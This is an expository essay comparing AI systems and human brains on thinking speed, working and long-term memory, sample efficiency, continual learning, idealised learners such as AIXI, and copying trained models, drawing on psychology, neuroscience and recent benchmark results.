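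In the same 15 milliseconds, a signal in fibre travels 3,000 kilometres. A machine spread across a continent could therefore be about as well connected as a brain, provided it thought at human speed. If it thought 10,000 times faster, the same delay would feel like two and a half minutes. To keep delays in proportion to a brain's, the machine would have to fit within:

3,000 km ÷ speedup

Signals can't travel faster than light, so a machine that thinks faster has to be smaller if its parts are to communicate as quickly, relative to its thinking speed, as the parts of a brain do. It could be at most about 300 metres across at 10,000 times human speed, the size of a large building, and about 3 metres across at a million times. A 3-metre machine running at that speed would have to get rid of an enormous amount of heat.

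Brains have faced a similar problem. Jiang describes research showing that brain rhythms kept nearly the same timing across mammals, even though brain volume grew several thousandfold during evolution. A small number of thick, fast axons may have made up for the longer distances.

Current AI systems housed in one building run far below the speed limit set by light. Even when a system writes 750 tokens a second, light in fibre could travel about 270 kilometres in the time it takes to write one. A machine could also grow well beyond these sizes if its distant parts worked mostly independently and exchanged results only occasionally, but it would then be more like a group than one fast mind.

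## How much can be held in mind and remembered

Even a very fast mind can use only the information available to it at each step of its thinking. Psychologists distinguish working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, from long-term memory, which holds what the person has learned. In a language model, the context window and activations serve roughly as working memory, and the weights as long-term memory.

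### About four chunks

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can keep about seven items in short-term memory. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviewed later experiments and concluded that the real limit is lower. People reach seven by silently repeating the items or grouping them. When experimenters prevent this, by showing many items too briefly to rehearse or by making people repeat a single word while they watch, people remember about four items on average.

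Cowan counts in chunks, which are groups of concepts with strong associations to one another and much weaker ones to the other chunks in use. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS are twelve chunks, far too many to hold in mind, for someone who sees no pattern in them, but only four for someone who recognises the FBI, CBS, IBM and the IRS. Learning therefore lets people think about much more at once, but only when the material is familiar.

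Some psychologists reject a fixed limit of four items. They think that short-term memories fade unless people rehearse them, or that different kinds of material have separate limits. The dispute is hard to settle because when an item seems to have faded, a newer one may have displaced it.

*Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence* (2015) cites research in which working-memory capacity correlated strongly with IQ. A likely reason is that people have to hold several facts in mind to see how they fit together. Four facts form 6 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The correlation doesn't show that a larger working memory would by itself improve reasoning, since another ability, such as keeping attention on a task, could raise both working-memory capacity and IQ.

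### Text that does not fade

A transformer can look up far more than four items, because attention reaches every earlier position in the context window and nothing stored there fades. Oh and Linzen give the example of a text that mentions onions twice, thousands of words apart, where a model can retrieve the first mention to predict the second. Models also make fewer errors than people with sentences such as "The keys on the table is rusty", where "table" interferes with the memory of the real subject, "keys".

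The leading models tested in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) have context windows of 256,000 to a million tokens. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or seven or eight books.

Storing everything does not guarantee finding it, because the attention shares have to add up to one. Suppose the relevant token scores 10 and N other tokens score 0. The relevant token's share is then:

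e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + N)

In softmax attention, if the relevant token scores 10 and all others score 0, the relevant token gets 96% of the attention when there are 1,000 others, 18% when there are 100,000, and 2% when there are a million. Training can counter this by producing larger gaps between the scores. Close matches are harder to deal with, because if eight other tokens also score 10, the relevant one gets at most a ninth of the attention.

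### Finding one fact and relating many

In the best-known long-context test, a model has to find one fact hidden in a long text. Leading models now do so well on RULER, a standard set of long-context tasks, that *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) calls it largely saturated.

Other tasks can be much harder in texts of the same length. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In texts of up to 28,000 tokens, the model always found a fact placed at a fixed position, but when it had to track a variable through six steps, its accuracy fell to about 30% by 16,000 tokens.

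*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models with questions about a whole text. In half of the test, the text is a long list of short items, each with a user and a date. A question might ask whether one kind of item became more common after a certain day. Each item is easy to classify, but the answer may depend on every line. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.9 out of 100 on texts of 8,000 tokens and 62.4 on texts of 128,000. GPT-5 fell from 85.6 to 46.4. When the researchers printed the correct label beside every item, scores rose by only about 1 to 11 points, so the main difficulty was picking out the relevant items and counting them.

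These scores are still impressive by human standards. A person needs more than six hours to read a text of 128,000 tokens, and hardly anyone could answer such questions afterwards without notes.

Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, made a task harder without making the text longer. They gave models about 26,000 random eight-letter strings and asked them to find five neighbouring strings that were already in alphabetical order. In some versions they added eight decoys, each an alphabetical run of five with two strings swapped. In another they asked for the longest alphabetical run, so the model had to rule out all the others.

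| Task, in about 128,000 tokens | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the ordered run of five | 97% | 62% |
| The same, with decoys scattered through the text | 1% | 0% |
| The same, with decoys close to the answer | 98% | 70% |
| Find the longest ordered run | 23% | 12% |

The models could reject decoys that were close together, but not when they had to find and check similar candidates throughout a long text. Many failures came from running out of tokens. When Jain and Velingker raised the output limit from 16,000 tokens to 128,000, GPT-5.4 found the basic run 92% of the time. Results on the harder versions also improved with more tokens but remained worse than on the basic one.

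A person who can hold four chunks in mind could find the longest run by moving a finger down the list and remembering the best run so far. At one string a second, this would take a little over seven hours. The task needs a systematic procedure more than a large memory. The theoretical limits on a single forward pass do not rule it out for a transformer, which could compare all neighbouring strings in parallel. Better training might therefore remove much of this weakness.

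How much a model uses evidence also depends on where the evidence appears in the text. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 used evidence near the middle least, even in texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. People who memorise a list also tend to forget the middle, though probably for different reasons.

The Prolog study tested models on chains of deduction in a logic programming language. Most models' accuracy dropped sharply beyond 10 steps, while GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to 16. All the problems fitted easily into the context windows, but longer chains came with longer texts, so text length may explain part of the drop. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may do better on all these tests.

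### How much the weights can store

A model without access to other sources has to answer from its weights when the context window does not contain the information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much weights can hold. They trained small models on random strings of tokens, which a model can predict only by memorising them. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, each random token carries 11 bits. The better a trained model predicts the strings, the fewer bits it takes to record them with the model's help, and the saving is the amount memorised:

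bits memorised = 11 × (number of tokens) − (sum of −log₂ p over all the tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. As the researchers added more strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 made little difference. For a model with a trillion parameters, this gives:

10¹² parameters × 3.6 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 450 billion bytes, or 450 gigabytes

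This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in these measurements had only 20 million parameters. The figure also depends on what the model has to memorise. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts that appeared 1,000 times each in training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels. At those rates, a trillion parameters would hold about 250 or 100 gigabytes.

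Even at the highest estimate, a model can store only a small part of its training text. Developers trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. At four characters per token and one bit per character, that text contains about 60 trillion bits, about 2,000 times what the weights could hold at 3.6 bits each. Such a model has to keep general patterns and lose most details. Models that Morris and colleagues trained on real text memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to generalise.

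Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. However, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters if training repeated each fact 100 times. The two estimates cover different facts and numbers of repetitions. A model may not memorise a fact that appears only a few times in training, even if it has spare capacity.

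A model can have a large memory without being slow. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models using under 9% of their weights for each token could store nearly as much as models of the same size that used all their weights.

### How much people retain

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, used people's performance to estimate how much they hold in long-term memory. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains the main method. People read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, then took a test minutes to days later. Many tests were multiple-choice, so even a vague memory could help. To allow for lucky guesses, researchers often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material. Landauer converted the difference into bits and divided by the study time, which gave close to 2 bits a second for every kind of material.

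At that rate, 70 years of 16-hour days would add up to about 3 billion bits. Landauer also accounted for forgetting, and his various methods gave about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, put an adult's knowledge of English at only 12.5 million bits, nearly all of it word meanings. They also cite a published critique of Landauer's estimate, to which he replied.

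Estimates based on synapse counts are far larger. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, examined pairs of synapses in rat brain tissue that one axon had formed on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair had received the same signals, so any difference in their size showed how imprecisely synapses record their history. *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence* multiplies this work's figure of 4.6 bits per synapse by 100 trillion synapses to get 4.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 57,500 gigabytes. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives a lower estimate, 1.9 to 3.4 bits per synapse, which would still come to tens of thousands of gigabytes.

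| Measure | Model with a trillion parameters | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Raw storage | 2,000 GB, at 16 bits per parameter | About 57,500 GB, at 4.6 bits per synapse |
| Information retained | 450 GB, extrapolated from random strings | About 0.125 GB, estimated from memory tests |

The brain has nearly 30 times as much storage as the model by the first measure, but the model retains 3,600 times as much as the brain by the second. Synapse counts describe how much information someone could read off the synapses with perfect instruments, which *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes from how much a network of neurons can store and reliably retrieve. Landauer's figure covers only what people could show on a test, and Merkle notes that it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

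The 450 gigabytes are not fully comparable with Landauer's figure either. Morris and colleagues trained their models on the same strings repeatedly until the models could hold no more, while most of Landauer's subjects studied the material briefly, and nobody has filled a human memory to capacity. Large models probably retain far more text and many more facts than any person, but the factor of 3,600 is very uncertain.

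Landauer suspected that people can retrieve facts flexibly because the brain has much more hardware than it needs for storage. If so, a machine that packed its memory as tightly as possible might retrieve facts less flexibly.

### How each kind of memory fails

People forget details faster than general ideas. Years after taking a psychology course, former students had forgotten more of the researchers' names than of the concepts. People also fill gaps with plausible guesses and experience the result as a memory. In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and others how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. A week later, the "smashed" group was more likely to remember broken glass, although the film showed none.

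Language models produce plausible inventions too, such as references to papers that do not exist. Scoring can encourage this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can only help. If a wrong answer costs c points, a guess that is right with probability p has an expected score of:

p − c × (1 − p)

If a model gains one point for a right answer, loses c points for a wrong one and scores zero for not answering, its expected score from answering is p − c(1 − p), where p is its chance of being right. This is positive only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, so it also has to judge its own certainty well.

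A more cautious model can give fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones, as results from *Oolong* show. With texts of 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right. GPT-5.2 gave far fewer wrong answers, but it answered only 17% of all the questions correctly, compared with 37% for GPT-5.

Models can also learn a fact in only one direction. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" teaches a model to predict the mother's name after the son's, but doesn't necessarily teach it to predict the son's name after the mother's. People have a milder form of the problem. They usually find it harder to recite the alphabet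 backwards than forwards, for example.

Those figures are too old to show how often current models fail this way. Developers can reduce these failures by adding text to the training data that states facts in both orders, and a model can usually use a fact in either direction when the sentence is in its context window. But next-token training still runs in one direction, so failures are most likely for facts that rarely appear in the training data.

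### Files and search

People can work with far more than four chunks by writing on paper, and models can do something similar with files, which can hold exact records. Models can also search for a recent fact or a source to check a doubtful answer, and they can write programs. A few lines of code would find the longest ordered run in Jain and Velingker's list without error.

Notes are most useful when they reduce how much a model has to relate at once. On 174 tasks in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026), models that read all the records got between 28% and 43% right. They did better when given a compact summary of the totals. *Trained Agentic Context Management* trained an open model to manage its own context. The model did worse than GPT-5.4 on short documents from *Oolong* but matched it on documents longer than 40,000 tokens, where GPT-5.4's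 performance began to decline. However, the trained model's summaries lost information on a task that required counting common words.

Search has a different weakness. It finds passages that resemble the query, so it may miss relevant remarks that are scattered and worded in many ways. The other half of *Oolong* consists of questions about transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, such as how often the players cast a certain kind of spell. When Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and up to five steps, it scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read the whole transcript. A better search agent might close some of this gap.

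Long tasks also fill the context window with the model's own work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes agents that reread files, repeat failed commands and write redundant summaries. One proposed remedy lets an agent work on a subtask separately and bring back only a short summary. This saves room, but the summary may omit a detail that turns out to matter later.

### Relating a whole field at once

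In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed a link between two groups of medical papers. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, tend to have unusually viscous blood. The two groups hardly cited each other, and nobody had published the idea that fish oil might help these patients. A search for treatments of Raynaud's would not have found the papers on fish oil.

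Suppose a field has 10,000 papers, and each of 100 specialists knows a different 100 of them. The field contains about 50 million pairs of papers. Each specialist can compare 4,950 pairs from memory, so together they cover 495,000, or about 1%. For the other 99%, no specialist knows both papers. Real specialists read more widely and talk to one another, but they still have to guess which of the things they know would matter to a colleague.

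The field's 10,000 papers, at 10,000 tokens each, would fill 100 context windows of a million tokens. Present systems could compare the papers two at a time, which might be enough to find links like Swanson's. But the papers form about 167 billion sets of three, and some patterns appear only across dozens of papers. A mind that could relate the whole literature at once might notice that many small anomalies have a single explanation, or that forty accepted results depend on one faulty measurement. A team could check either idea, but perhaps no member would know enough of the evidence to propose it.

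This kind of memory would help a machine meet Genewein and colleagues' standard of outperforming a whole research field. The machine would also need good judgment, because most of the possible connections in a literature are coincidences. Papers also leave out many failed experiments and much practical know-how, so even a machine that had connected everything in print would need new experiments to find out which of its ideas were true.

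## How much experience learning requires

A machine that had connected all published knowledge would still have to learn from new experience, and the less experience it needed, the faster it could improve. Sample efficiency measures how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Brains appear to be much more sample-efficient than today's neural networks.

### A child's words and a model's

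A typical English-speaking child has heard at most 100 million words by the age of 12, according to Oh and Linzen, while developers trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion:

15,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 150,000

The larger number is in tokens, so the ratio in words is closer to 110,000. Hearing 15 trillion words at the child's pace would take 1.8 million years.

This comparison leaves out what children learn by seeing, touching and doing things. If one eye sends the brain up to 100 million bits a second, it sends up to about 2 × 10¹⁶ bits over 12 years of 14-hour days, several hundred times the information in Llama 3's training text. But one moment's view is nearly the same as the next, and most of what a child sees has little to do with language. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk, so vision can't explain the whole gap.

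Models also learn far more than any child, in subjects as varied as tax law, organic chemistry and Portuguese. If most of the 15 trillion words go towards this knowledge, a model that only had to match a child's command of language might need much less text.

### Models trained on a child's share of text

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how little text a language model can learn from. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

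*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. No entry matched people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The paper also describes a study in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant.

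The fourth round, in 2026, added Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports a top English BLiMP score of 80.75% on the public leaderboard on 6 May. When Alex Warstadt and colleagues introduced the test in 2020, individual people agreed with its answers about 89% of the time.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, argue that such scores make the models look more child-like than they are. The rules allow ten passes over the text, so a model can process a billion words, while a child hears each sentence once. The winner of the second round used a mixture in which only about 10% of the words came from speech to children. Choosing the better of two sentences is also easier than judging one by itself, as people can. More realistic training text did not consistently help, and neither did presenting the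 material from simple to complex, roughly as children meet it.

The organisers have also let entrants train on pictures or use feedback from a larger model, which bears on the objection that children see and interact as well as hear language. In the third round, only one team entered a model trained on pictures, and it scored below the organisers' baseline models. Models that used feedback from a larger model generally did worse than those trained on text alone. One team's attempt is weak evidence about pictures, and Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the image data they supplied held performance back. Still, nobody has shown that adding these experiences closes the gap.

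The facts objection is partly right. Networks can learn much of grammar from a hundred million words, so the ratio of 150,000 greatly overstates their inefficiency at learning it. The models' weakness in reasoning and conversation is harder to attribute to a lack of facts, because children manage both with the same number of words.

### What evolution may have supplied

Unlike an untrained network, a newborn's brain already has a great deal of structure, so one could count evolution as its pretraining. But the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes (3 billion letters at 2 bits each), far too little to specify the strength of each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses.

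In *Model Connectomes*, Kotar and Tuckute (2025) tested whether a compact inheritance can reduce the data a learner needs. They trained a small language model with 124 million weights on up to 4 billion tokens, then removed the 20% of weights closest to zero. They reset every remaining weight to the same size, keeping only its sign, and trained again. After six generations of this, about a quarter of the connections were left. They then trained a new model, starting with this wiring, on just 100 million tokens.

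The model with inherited wiring predicted text better than a standard model trained on the same 100 million tokens, while a model with equally sparse random wiring did worse than both. In a larger trial, a model that started with 417 million weights and kept 109 million did about as well after 100 million tokens as a standard model with 124 million weights did after 4 billion. Storing the inherited wiring takes roughly one bit per possible connection, or about 16 megabytes for the smaller model, so something like it would easily fit into a genome.

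The experiment shows that a small inheritance can replace a lot of experience, but not how much evolution gave children for language in particular. The model's ancestors had trained on billions of tokens of similar text, whereas human language is young by evolutionary standards, and genes can't encode English vocabulary. Kotar and Tuckute don't claim to imitate real evolution, which didn't start with a densely connected brain and prune it.

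### How networks and brains assign credit

After a mistake, a learner has to work out which of its connections to change. Backpropagation does this exactly. In the smallest useful example, an input of 1 passes through a weight of 2 and then a weight of 3, which gives an output of 6. The correct output is 5, and the penalty is half the squared error. At this point, a small rise in the output increases the penalty by the same amount, so the output's slope is 1. The slopes for the weights follow from it:

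slope for the later weight = 1 × 2 (the value it received) = 2

slope for the earlier weight = 1 × 3 (the later weight) × 1 (the input) = 3

Moving each weight against its slope, by 0.01 times that slope, changes the weights to 1.97 and 2.98 and lowers the output to about 5.87. In a large network, the training program reuses the slopes from later layers to calculate those for earlier ones. It can therefore find the slope for every weight, even when there are billions, with about twice the computation of a forward pass.

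To find the slope for the earlier weight, the program had to know the later one. Synapses have no obvious way to get this information, because spikes travel along an axon in one direction and a synapse has no access to the strengths of synapses further on. The learning that neuroscientists observe is mostly local. At many synapses, the connection strengthens if the sending neuron fires a few milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if the order is reversed. Chemicals such as dopamine can then signal to a whole region that something turned out better than expected. A simple version of the rule is:

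change in strength = learning rate × sender's activity × receiver's activity × reward signal

Rewarding a success strengthens every recently active synapse, including those that didn't contribute to it. These accidental changes average out over many trials, but the more synapses there are, the more trials this takes.

It is therefore odd that the brain needs less experience. It may approximate backpropagation in a way researchers haven't identified, perhaps through its many connections from later areas back to earlier ones. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that small artificial networks can learn even when fixed random connections carry the errors back. Similar methods have had trouble with large networks and hard tasks, so the idea that the brain approximates backpropagation remains a hypothesis.

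Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation in the 1980s, suggested in 2023 that it may be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. Language models then had at most about a trillion connections, around a hundredth as many as a brain, yet they held far more knowledge than any one person. Backpropagation may be better at packing knowledge into few connections, while the brain has many connections but little experience to learn from. A 70-year life lasts 2.2 billion seconds, so a brain has about 45,000 synapses for every second of experience. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, by contrast, was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens for every parameter. A learner with many connections relative to its experience can use them to learn more from each experience.

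This would explain why networks can be worse than brains at learning from little data and better at storing a lot of knowledge. But Hinton's comparison doesn't separate the effect of the learning algorithm from the effect of the amount of training. Nobody knows how much a brain would retain of 15 trillion words, and much of the brain handles vision and movement rather than facts.

### Why new training overwrites old skills

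Training a network on something new can also undo what it learned earlier, a problem people largely avoid. Suppose a tiny network computes w₁a + w₂b, with both weights equal to 1, and correctly answers 2 when a and b are both 1. New training then requires an answer of 3 when a is 1 and b is 0. Only w₁ affects this answer, so training raises it to 3, and the network's answer to the old question becomes 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would answer both questions correctly. Training that alternates between the questions would find those weights, but training on the new question alone never changes w₂.

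In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on sums with 1 and then on sums with 2. As it learned the new sums, it lost the old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In a large network, each weight contributes to many skills, so changing weights to improve one skill can damage others that seem unrelated.

People forget too, but learning Italian doesn't normally make someone forget how to drive. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed an explanation now known as complementary learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores individual events in patterns that overlap little with one another. It later reactivates these patterns, particularly during sleep, and the cortex gradually learns from the repeats, which are mixed with older memories. This gives the cortex something like the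 alternating practice that solved the two-question problem.

Some of the evidence comes from Henry Molaison, a patient who had most of his hippocampus removed on both sides in 1953. Afterwards he could form hardly any new memories of events, but he kept many from years before the operation and could still learn some physical skills with practice. Recordings from rats also show that hippocampal cells that fired together while the rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. The theory leaves some things unexplained, such as why people can sometimes quickly add a fact to their existing knowledge if it fits well.

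Engineers have copied the idea by mixing old examples into new training. Another method, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, makes important weights harder to change:

penalty = new task's penalty + (λ/2) × sum of Fᵢ × (wᵢ − old wᵢ)²

Fᵢ estimates how much the old skill depends on weight i, and λ sets how strongly to protect that skill. A high λ preserves the old skill but makes new ones harder to learn.

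A company that has kept its training data can always retrain a model on old and new material together, so the main problems forgetting causes are the expense and delay of retraining. To learn continually, a model would have to update after every useful experience, cheaply and without supervision. This would also make the model harder to check, because it could drift away from the version its developers had tested.

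### Learning without changing the weights

Today's models do learn quickly from information in a prompt. If someone explains an invented language's grammar there, a model may immediately translate sentences into that language. Part of the mechanism is an attention pattern called an induction head, which finds an earlier appearance of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. If a text introduces "Dr Velmora", the model can produce "Velmora" the next time it reaches "Dr".

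Models acquire the ability to learn from a prompt through extensive training. Charpentier and colleagues found 100 million words too few for them to do it reliably, and cite evidence that induction heads appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Once fully trained, a model can learn quickly, so the 150,000-to-1 ratio is a poor guide to how much experience it needs for its next task.

The context window does part of what the hippocampus does, recording new information immediately and without damaging old skills. But this information isn't transferred into the weights, so the learning is lost when the conversation ends. Notes in files can carry facts and instructions into later conversations, but they work much less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as an experienced doctor's sense that something is wrong with a patient. Continual learning therefore remains a weakness of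 current models, though Genewein and colleagues call it a very active area of research.

### Learning unfamiliar games

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a benchmark the foundation built to test how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks. The benchmark is a collection of small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours. Depending on the game, players can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. They aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to experiment to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning, and then plan. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

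The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural symbols, so the games require only basic notions such as objects, inside and outside, and gravity. They checked that the games differed enough by testing whether one program, at most half as long as two separate solutions, could solve two of them. They also ran up to a million random moves to make sure luck could not get a player past any level after the first.

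If a model solves a level, its score depends on how many actions it took compared with a typical human tester:

score for a level = (human's actions ÷ model's actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions therefore gets only 25%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking does not lower the score, because only moves in the game count. The benchmark thus measures how efficiently a model uses experience, not computation.

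People could solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes its moves back. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and compresses long histories. Without the saved reasoning, a model has to work out again anything it understood but didn't write down. OpenAI's July article *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. With these features on, Sol solved all six levels of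 one game, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Memory mattered more to Astra's score than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its result at maximum effort in the Standard harness. On games that both set-ups solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

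On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, a large improvement on Sol's 7.8%. Many reports instead compared Sol's score with the 99.9% that Astra reached with the adapter. The adapter may be fairer for comparing AI with people, though, since human players remember what they were thinking a move ago.

ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote the rules of each game as short logical statements, in a shorthand it had developed. Its efficiency is good evidence that machines don't always need far more experience than people to learn something new. Only months earlier, ARC Prize had argued in a paper that highly efficient adaptation was still well out of reach.

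The result has limits. The games are small and wait for the player to move, and mistakes have minor consequences. Astra may also have practised on many similar puzzles. The foundation believes models did this with its earlier benchmarks, because Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning without being told it. Human testers also bring years of practice with games and physical objects. Whatever Astra learns in a game stays in its context and notes, so the test doesn't measure continual learning in the weights.

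### The best possible learner

Astra beat typical testers, but people are not the limit of sample efficiency. The nearest thing to a limit comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives each one a starting weight:

weight = 2^(−length of the program in bits)

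Suppose the data are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. A program that keeps doubling predicts 32. Another program counts the regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of points on it, and it predicts 31. If the doubling program is 20 bits long and the circle program is 35, the method gives the doubling program 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times as much weight. If the next number is 31, the method rules out the doubling program, and the circle program's share of the weight grows.

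If a sequence of zeros and ones follows a fixed rule, and the program for that rule is K bits long, the method makes at most K mistakes in predicting the sequence. It predicts whichever digit is favored by the programs with more total weight, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1, so after m mistakes at most 2^(−m) is left. The true program is never eliminated, so what is left always includes its weight of 2^(−K), which means m can't exceed K. A rule that takes 1,000 bits to write down therefore causes at most 1,000 mistakes, even in a sequence of a trillion digits.

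AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends this from predicting to acting. It treats every possible program as a possible world, and picks the action with the highest expected reward across all the worlds that fit its experience. It explores when what it could learn is likely to bring more reward later, and otherwise doesn't. Shane Legg and Hutter turned this into a measure of intelligence:

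score = sum over all computable environments of 2^(−K) × average reward in that environment

K is the length of the shortest program for the environment, so simple environments count for more. No agent can score higher than AIXI on average, but Genewein and colleagues stress that a specialised system can beat it on a particular task. They add that AIXI is a learning method, so either it should be compared with a network together with its training procedure, or a trained network should be compared with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data.

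No computer can run AIXI or Solomonoff induction, because some programs run forever without producing the next digit, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance. K is also incomputable, and it depends somewhat on the programming language. So nobody can calculate an AI system's exact Legg-Hutter score or say what percentage of the ideal a child reaches.

The bound is still useful for distinguishing how much a learner could learn from the data and how much it does learn. An estimate in the previous section put an adult's knowledge of English at about 12.5 million bits. At five characters a word and one bit a character, the speech a child hears by age 12 contains up to 500 million bits. It therefore seems possible for a learner to need fewer words than a child does, although even an ideal learner could not know an arbitrary word before encountering it.

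The theory also suggests that a machine might learn from less experience by doing more computation on each observation. A system that compared its experience with a million hypotheses could find the right one sooner than a system that tried ten. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large network to predict varied data may be a rough, practical approximation of Solomonoff induction. But they also note that brute-force approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady gains, so much depends on finding better methods. More computation also can't settle a question that the data leave open. If two equally simple theories of a disease predict every result obtained so far, even AIXI would need another experiment to choose between them.

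## Copying, pooling and editing a mind stored as data

A digital mind can pass on what it has learned to every copy of itself, because a trained model is a file. At 16 bits per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes. A network link that carries 400 billion bits a second, an ordinary speed in an AI data centre, can copy it in 40 seconds, and the copy has all the skills of the original. Sotala contrasts this with people, who need two or three decades before they can do productive work and cost an American family over $200,000 to raise. Each copy still needs chips to run on, so the available hardware limits how many can run at once.

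### Train once, run many times

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Because of backpropagation, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as writing one, so training on 15 trillion tokens takes as much as writing 45 trillion. If the training took 90 days, the same chips could afterwards write 5.8 million tokens a second, enough for about 107,000 copies at 54 tokens a second each. Fetching weights from memory would reduce this number, but a company that trained one expert-level system could still soon run thousands of copies.

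Software can also save a model's working state, which in a language model consists mainly of the keys and values for the text so far. A model could study a large program once, and a hundred copies could then start from that point, each looking for a different fault. Genewein and colleagues add that an operator can halt an instance for any length of time and then resume it. Sotala describes copying an upload, a human mind transferred to a computer, while it is rested and going back to that copy when it tires. Language models don't tire, but they often work less well as the context window fills up, so going back to an earlier saved state can help them too.

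In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom point out that an operator could delete a mind and immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition. They leave open whether an exact copy of a mind would be a new person or the same person running twice.

Copies also share every flaw, so a misleading document that fools one will probably fool the others.

### Averaging what the copies learn

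Identical copies can learn from different experiences and combine the results. Each copy works out the slope of the penalty for every weight, as in ordinary training. The copies then average their slopes and all make the same change:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × (sum of the copies' slopes ÷ number of copies)

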